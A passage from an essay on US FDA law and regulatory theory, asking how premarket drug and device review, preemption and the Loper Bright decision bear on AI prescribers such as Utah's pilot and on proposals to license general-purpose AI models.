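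### After *Loper Bright*

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in June 2024, less than two months after the FDA issued the laboratory rule. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. Papagiannopoulos suggests the rule might have survived under *Chevron*. Jordan found the statute so clear that he would probably have rejected the rule anyway, but another judge might have found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the FDA.

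Zettler and her co-authors criticised *Genus*, the 2021 decision on contrast agents, as divisive. The decision was an earlier sign of how closely a court might hold the FDA to its statute. Its consequences were milder than those of the Texas ruling because the product remained under FDA regulation. The Texas ruling removed the tests from device regulation without putting them under any other FDA review.

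Courts still trust the FDA on science. Sharkey and Kenny, in *FDA Leads, States Must Follow* (2024), find that direct challenges to FDA decisions rarely succeed. In one of their examples, an appeals court refused to second-guess the FDA's finding that a device was not substantially equivalent to those on the market. So the FDA will probably win if the maker of an X-ray program disputes the agency's view of the program's error rates, but a court will interpret the statute independently if the dispute is over whether the program is a device.

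This affects the case for Zettler's broad view of FDA authority. She bases her argument about claims to affect the body on statutory text, and a court could still adopt her reading as the best one. Her examples of how the agency has treated similar products now carry less weight, at least where the text favors a different reading.

### Utah lets an AI prescribe

A Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly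 200 common medications.

The state is treating the program much like a new doctor who is supervised less over time. The FDA could regard the same program as software intended to treat disease. The exclusion for clinical decision support would be unlikely to exempt the program, because it makes the decision itself. The Texas ruling does not help much either if no professional is ordinarily involved.

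Zettler has published nothing about these pilots, but her 2017 discussion of "right to try" laws deals with a closely comparable case. More than thirty states had passed these laws to let seriously ill patients obtain unapproved drugs without going through the FDA. She explained that a company could obey both state and federal rules by also getting the FDA's permission, so the state laws neither made federal compliance impossible nor freed the company from federal requirements. By the same reasoning, Utah's approval cannot replace any FDA authorisation the software needs, though the FDA could choose not to enforce that requirement.

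Federal drug law also requires that prescriptions for prescription drugs come from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer them, and the states decide who has a licence. It is doubtful that a program can be such a practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify if the state authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. The system would need permission from both regulators whether it is a product or a service.

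Zettler suggests that states sometimes regulate to put pressure on the federal government, even when a law might change little. She counted 11 news articles about Zohydro in the two months after 28 state attorneys general wrote to the FDA, and 171 in the two months after Massachusetts banned the drug and Vermont restricted it. She also observes that marijuana sellers made much more use of permissive state laws than drug companies did, perhaps because the sellers had no other business before the FDA. A start-up whose only product is an AI prescriber may feel just as free to use such laws.

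### When a state is stricter than the FDA

A state may also want to block an AI product that the FDA has allowed. Since August 2025, for example, Illinois has barred companies from providing AI therapy without a licensed professional. Zettler's work on the abortion drug mifepristone is more relevant to such conflicts. The FDA approved the drug in 2000 and later let pharmacies mail it and clinicians other than physicians prescribe it. In 2022, Zettler and Ameet Sarpatwari published *State Restrictions on Mifepristone Access: The Case for Federal Preemption*, and they wrote a longer article on the subject with two colleagues.

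The FDA had weighed the benefits of the opioid Zohydro against the danger of abuse and had chosen its own safeguards. In Zettler's analysis, a state that banned the drug because it disliked the result was obstructing the federal scheme, even if its order applied only to prescribers. Sharkey and Kenny defend a similar rule, under which states may not undercut the FDA's judgment of a drug's risks but may fill gaps where the agency has not acted. *Federal Preemption and the Post-Dobbs Reproductive Freedom Frontier* (2023) reaches a more limited conclusion, that the argument is good for uses on the FDA-approved label and weaker for other uses.

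Courts have not always accepted this argument. GenBioPro, which makes generic mifepristone, used it to challenge West Virginia's abortion restrictions, and a federal appeals court ruled against the company in 2025.

Zettler has not extended this argument to AI, and doing so requires some care. Device law has an express preemption clause, which bars states from imposing certain requirements that differ from federal ones. The Supreme Court has given the clause much more force for devices with premarket approval than for those with 510(k) clearance. The maker of an AI therapist with premarket approval would therefore have a fairly strong case against a state ban, especially if the FDA had considered whether patients could use the product safely without a clinician. The maker of a wellness chatbot that the FDA had never reviewed would have a weak case, because the ban would not contradict any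 federal judgment of the chatbot's safety. FDA restraint may therefore leave the companies that welcome it more exposed to state regulation.

### Should the FDA test an AI doctor's competence?

The FDA authorises a device for stated uses, but an AI that does a doctor's work may handle hundreds of medical complaints, and testing it on each one separately would be slow. In 2026 this led to a debate about whether the agency should assess the "competency" of such a system, which is closer to how a medical board judges a doctor than to ordinary device review.

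Zettler's writing supports part of this idea. She sees no constitutional obstacle to federal regulation of medical practice, and her 2015 test favours it where the states cannot deal with a national problem. A faulty AI prescriber could repeat the same mistake in every state that used it, while each state board saw only its own patients. That seems a good reason for federal review. The case is weaker for a small acne pilot in Utah, which the state can supervise and stop.

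The statute is a more serious difficulty because it ties each authorisation to particular uses. The FDA could probably accept an examination in simulated cases as evidence that a device is safe and effective for its intended use, but it would be much harder to find authority in the statute for a general permission to practise medicine, like a doctor's licence. After *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to accept the FDA's view that it has that power. The agency would also need a way to supervise the system after authorising it, much as a medical board can suspend a doctor who becomes unsafe, because an AI's competence may change with its next update.

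## Whether FDA review before sale is a model for AI in general

For about a decade, lawyers, politicians and AI executives have suggested that the most capable AI systems should need government permission before release, and many of them cite the FDA as the model. Zettler has neither endorsed nor rejected that idea in any known publication. Two of her co-authors, Nicholson Price and Nathan Cortez of Southern Methodist University, write about medical AI, but their views are not evidence of hers. Cortez, who also worked on the casebook, lists a 2026 article called *Chat M.D.* on his CV. Zettler has explained in detail why the FDA reviews products before sale and what can go wrong, but applying that account to AI in general is an inference from her work.

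### What premarket review is for

In her 2018 draft on non-therapeutic products, Zettler describes three purposes of premarket review: to protect consumers from unsafe or useless products, to make up for what buyers cannot find out themselves, and to make companies produce evidence they would not otherwise pay for.

The traditional reason for FDA review before sale is to protect consumers. Congress has often given the FDA more power after a disaster, such as the birth defects caused by thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. This reason applies less neatly to a general-purpose AI model, which can write, program, answer medical questions and operate other software, because the people harmed may not be its customers. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient who benefits from it, but if a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital's patients suffer. Drug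 regulators do sometimes consider harm to other people. The FDA weighed the danger of abuse for the opioid Zohydro, and in 2018 Zettler and two colleagues argued that the statute lets the agency take a "broad approach" to approvals.

The argument about buyers' knowledge applies to some products more than others. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot readily judge its quality, and an experience good if they can learn about its quality by using it. Zettler suggests that a wrinkle treatment may be an experience good, because the user can see the results in a mirror. Drugs for better concentration are harder to judge. Students take Ritalin and Adderall to improve their work, although studies have found only small effects, mostly in people who were already performing poorly.

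Customers can judge some of what a general-purpose model does, but not all of it. A customer can tell whether a chatbot has written a decent wedding speech, but probably not whether its code has a security hole, and can't easily find out whether the same model would help a stranger plan an attack. An expert reviewer would add little to the customer's judgment of the speech but would help a great deal with the other two questions.

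Zettler relies on the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg for the point that FDA review leads companies to produce evidence. Companies pay for expensive clinical trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. The FDA's restrictions on promoting unapproved uses also encourage research, since a company that could freely advertise a new use would have less reason to study it. Of the purposes of FDA review, producing evidence seems to transfer best to AI. A developer knows more about its model than anyone outside the company, but has commercial reasons to stop testing early and to keep embarrassing results private. A regulator that controlled entry to the market could demand the missing tests.

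Wanting much better evidence about AI does not by itself establish the need for a licence, because someone who wants it could prefer compulsory tests and penalties to individual approvals. Zettler points out that governments rarely demand such rigorous evidence for ordinary consumer goods. A badly made toy can kill an infant, yet no federal agency approves each toy sold in the United States. Toy makers have to meet detailed specifications instead.

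Official approval can also mislead people about what the government has checked. Zettler begins her draft with reports of costume contact lenses that injured people's eyes. The wearers believed the FDA had evaluated the lenses, but many of these lenses had apparently never gone through the required review. Similarly, people might trust a licensed AI model for tasks the regulator never examined.

### Approving a bad product or refusing a good one

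No practical amount of testing removes all doubt, so the FDA will sometimes approve a product that is unsafe or ineffective and sometimes refuse one that is safe and effective. Zettler uses the statistical terms for these mistakes, Type I and Type II errors respectively. Bad approvals injure patients and damage trust in the agency, while wrongful refusals keep people from treatments they may badly need. Asking for more evidence usually reduces bad approvals but also delays good products.

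Zettler thinks the right balance may depend on the product. A drug for a fatal disease with no treatment poses a different problem from another blood-pressure pill no better than existing ones. By analogy, the public would lose little if an AI regulator delayed a chatbot that barely improves on those already on sale. The decision would be harder for a model that might speed up the search for new antibiotics, especially since the same biological capabilities could make it more dangerous.

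To decide whether to delay an AI system for more testing, a regulator would need to estimate the chance of a serious flaw. For example, if six more months of testing would cost the public $1 billion in lost benefits but would reliably catch a flaw that could otherwise do $50 billion of damage, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of such a flaw is above 2%. At 1%, the expected damage is $500 million, and at 5% it is $2.5 billion. Drug reviewers can estimate many risks from trials and long experience with similar drugs. Nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters, so supporters and opponents of licensing can reach opposite answers from the same formula.

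The harm from a bad approval also depends on whether the regulator can undo it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers much faster than surgeons can remove a faulty implant, but it cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This is a reason to review open-weight models more strictly for catastrophic risks, although such models also let outside researchers look for faults that the developer missed.

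### One use at a time

The FDA judges a product for a particular use, and it can distinguish even between similar uses. Until 2006, for example, it authorised silicone breast implants for reconstruction but not for purely cosmetic surgery, while it authorised saline implants for both. Zettler thinks the agency probably believed that silicone carried greater risks, which only the benefits of reconstruction could justify.

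A general-purpose model has too many uses for this method. Its benefits and risks depend on whether it is drafting a letter, advising a suicidal teenager or controlling a company's payments. If a regulator reviewed only the main uses, people would still use the model for the rest. Drug law allows a similar gap for unapproved uses, but a trained prescriber decides whether the use makes sense. Most people who use a chatbot have no trained professional making that decision.

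Supporters of licensing can reasonably answer that a regulator could ask a few questions about the whole model, such as whether it would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, without trying to assess every use. That is more workable, but it is not much like FDA review, because the regulator would check for a short list of severe dangers and would not ask whether the model was effective or whether its benefits exceeded its risks. The FDA's method fits better where a company sells AI for a stated purpose, such as screening job applicants.

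Another difficulty is that the FDA cannot weigh social and moral objections. When it assessed animal cloning, the agency said Congress had not charged it with addressing "moral, religious, or ethical issues". Much of the opposition to AI concerns lost jobs, the power of a few companies, or the effect on children's friendships. An AI agency with the FDA's mandate could consider the effect on children's health, but would have to ignore most of these other objections. Congress could give it a wider mandate, but technical staff would then have to settle political disputes.

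Zettler's draft contains an argument for the narrower arrangement. She suggests that people may need reliable evidence about safety and effectiveness before they can settle the moral questions. They might feel differently about a brain enhancer with very low risks than about one with unknown risks. A safety review of AI could likewise inform a debate in Congress about jobs without deciding it.

### Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and arguments from innovation

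An AI developer may also argue that refusing to approve its model would slow progress. Drug companies' supporters have made similar arguments, and Sachs, Price and Zettler's *Rethinking Innovation at FDA* (2024) examines what happened when FDA officials accepted them. The article is almost entirely about drugs. Sachs, Price and Zettler think many of the arguments may apply to other products, but note that each type has its own legal requirements.

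In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare disease that gradually destroys muscle function. The main trial had twelve patients and no control group, and showed at best a very small increase in dystrophin, a muscle protein. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, argued that approval would keep a path open for such products, and that without it the manufacturer would lack the money to continue studying the drug and others like it. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, thought approval might instead discourage better treatments and encourage companies to apply before they had done the necessary research.

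Commissioner Robert Califf let the approval stand and said it would not set a general precedent. The FDA then approved two more dystrophin drugs from the same company, in 2019 and 2021, again amid doubts about the evidence. The trial behind the 2021 approval was larger, however, and had a placebo group. The FDA had asked for trials by 2020 to confirm that Exondys 51 helps patients, but they did not start until that year.

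The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm caused a bigger public dispute in 2021. The FDA approved it because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, although the agency's advisory committee had argued that this was unlikely to predict a benefit for patients. The FDA said when it announced the decision that the approval pathway could encourage more research and innovation. Three committee members resigned, and Medicare strictly limited its coverage of the drug.

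Sachs and colleagues conclude that the FDA should not give separate weight to future products when it decides whether a drug is safe and effective. Doing so is unnecessary if the drug already meets the standard, and lowers the standard if it does not. A lower standard would give patients and doctors less reason to trust an approval, and other companies would ask for the same treatment. The FDA would find it hard to refuse them because the law requires it to treat similar products alike.

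There is a strong case for leaving forecasts about drug innovation out of safety decisions, despite the objection, serious in principle, that future medicines also save lives and a regulator that ignores them will wrongly refuse approval too often. The FDA has no published strategy for promoting drug innovation and no obvious expertise in predicting it, and Woodcock and Borio forecast opposite results from the same approval.

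An AI company could make nearly the same argument as Woodcock, that it needs the income from its current model to build a safer one. By the article's reasoning, a safety reviewer should disregard that argument. If Congress wanted to support the company's research, it could do so openly with a grant, and the model would still have to pass its tests.

The article offers two approaches to FDA decisions that are not about safety and effectiveness, without choosing between them. In one, the FDA would make as few judgments about innovation as possible. It already lists the patents that drug companies submit without deciding whether they are valid. Congress could also move some incentive programmes to other bodies, such as the National Institutes of Health. In the other, the FDA would set up an office to collect data on how its decisions affect research, and would work more closely with the patent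 office and Medicare.

In *Redefining Innovation for Pharmaceutical Regulation*, an invited response, Deshmukh (2024) argued that nobody can decide who should regulate innovation without first defining it in a measurable way. In a 2013 review that Deshmukh cites, half of the studies measured innovation by the number of new drugs approved, and only a third looked at therapeutic value. Without an agreed measure, opponents can accuse almost any policy of harming innovation. The same is true of AI, where the number of new models is a poor measure of how much they help anyone. Deshmukh acknowledges that a definition involves value judgments, so it might not end the argument.

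### Staff, leaders and independence

A licensing system also needs an agency that can do the work. In *The FDA's Crisis is Everyone's Crisis*, Zettler and Cortez (2025) write that the health department fired roughly 700 FDA employees in February 2025, including people who oversaw device safety, before calling some back. On 1 April, the department fired about 3,500, nearly a fifth of the staff, and forced out several senior leaders. Former commissioner Scott Gottlieb reports in *Making the FDA Great Again* that the FDA's cancer centre has lost about half of its roughly 100 clinical reviewers since January 2025.

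The FDA's leadership has also changed repeatedly. Richard Pazdur resigned as the top drug regulator within weeks of taking the job because of concerns about the legality of a new review programme, according to the advocacy group Protect Our Care. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026. In November the White House withdrew its nomination of Heidi Overton as commissioner (Lupkin, 2026, *White House withdraws nominee for FDA commissioner*). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, then resigned, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner became the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

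These losses matter more under a licensing system than under one that relies on lawsuits after sale. If every release needs approval, a shortage of reviewers means either long delays or superficial checks. An AI agency might be short of experts from the start, because it would compete for the same people as the companies it regulated.

Political control is a separate problem. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), the FDA belongs to the executive branch and seven former commissioners have called for it to become independent, but recent trends at the Supreme Court cast doubt on the future of independent agencies. Three former federal officials, cited in a 2019 opinion column in Issues & Insights, objected that an independent FDA would not have to follow the Justice Department's policies.

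In their 2026 article on FDA independence, Zettler and Sachs write that former officials and scholars have supported greater independence "for good reason", but they see advantages in the present structure and think Congress may be able to protect career scientists' decisions without redesigning the agency. An informal version of that protection already existed in 2016, when Califf deferred to Woodcock on Exondys 51 partly because career staff, not political appointees, normally make approval decisions. Zettler later criticised the resulting approval, so keeping politicians out does not guarantee a sound decision. Keeping them out of AI licensing would still be valuable, because a president who controlled licences could use them to reward friendly companies and punish others.

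### Proposals for an AI regulator

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency. The agency would sort algorithms by their complexity and danger, set standards for many of them, and keep the riskiest off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. Tutt compares algorithms with drugs because it is hard to predict and explain what a complex algorithm will do. Zettler makes a similar point about credence goods. Tutt's proposal works best for an algorithm with a defined task.

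Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as licensing that requires a minimum set of experiments. They see several obstacles to applying it to the most advanced models: regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, harms may spread from one system or user to others, and different companies may build, adapt and deploy the same model. They do not reject the idea, but suggest that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing. That is sensible if serious harm is some years away, but a supporter of licensing would object that it may come sooner.

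In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, put more emphasis on evidence. It saw the FDA as an example of how regulation can produce information as well as safer products, and stressed that regulators need to know a product's benefits to judge whether its risks are acceptable. Zettler's account supports both points. Regulators could act on them by demanding evidence for each important use, without the government having to license whole models.

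The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require companies to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying the most advanced AI systems. This is a weaker requirement than approval, but it would give the government evidence about a system before the public used it.

The AI company Anthropic circulated a draft bill in 2026 that is further from the FDA model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), outside evaluators would not need a licence to test models, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

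Anthropic's draft would require the government to have enough evidence before it could stop a release, whereas drug law requires a company to have enough evidence before it can sell its product. Opponents of licensing have good reasons to prefer the draft's approach. Officials would have to justify their objections before a judge, a short-staffed agency could not hold up every model, and small developers would not need to pay for a long application. Leaving evaluators unlicensed would also make it easier for new testing groups to start work while testing methods are still changing.

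Supporters of licensing can answer that the developer holds most of the evidence and that a catastrophic risk may be impossible to prove until it is too late. Unlicensed evaluators might also compete for business by being lenient. Zettler's three purposes support the case for requiring evidence, but her account of the two errors does not establish how cautious an AI regulator should be.

From 1938, American law required a company to submit safety data before selling a new drug, but the company could go ahead if the FDA did not object within a set period. Under that system, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the applicant that its application was incomplete. In 1962 Congress replaced the system with one that required FDA approval for each new drug. A similar deadline for AI would prevent indefinite delays, but it would protect the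 public only if the reviewing agency had staff who could recognise an inadequate safety file in time.
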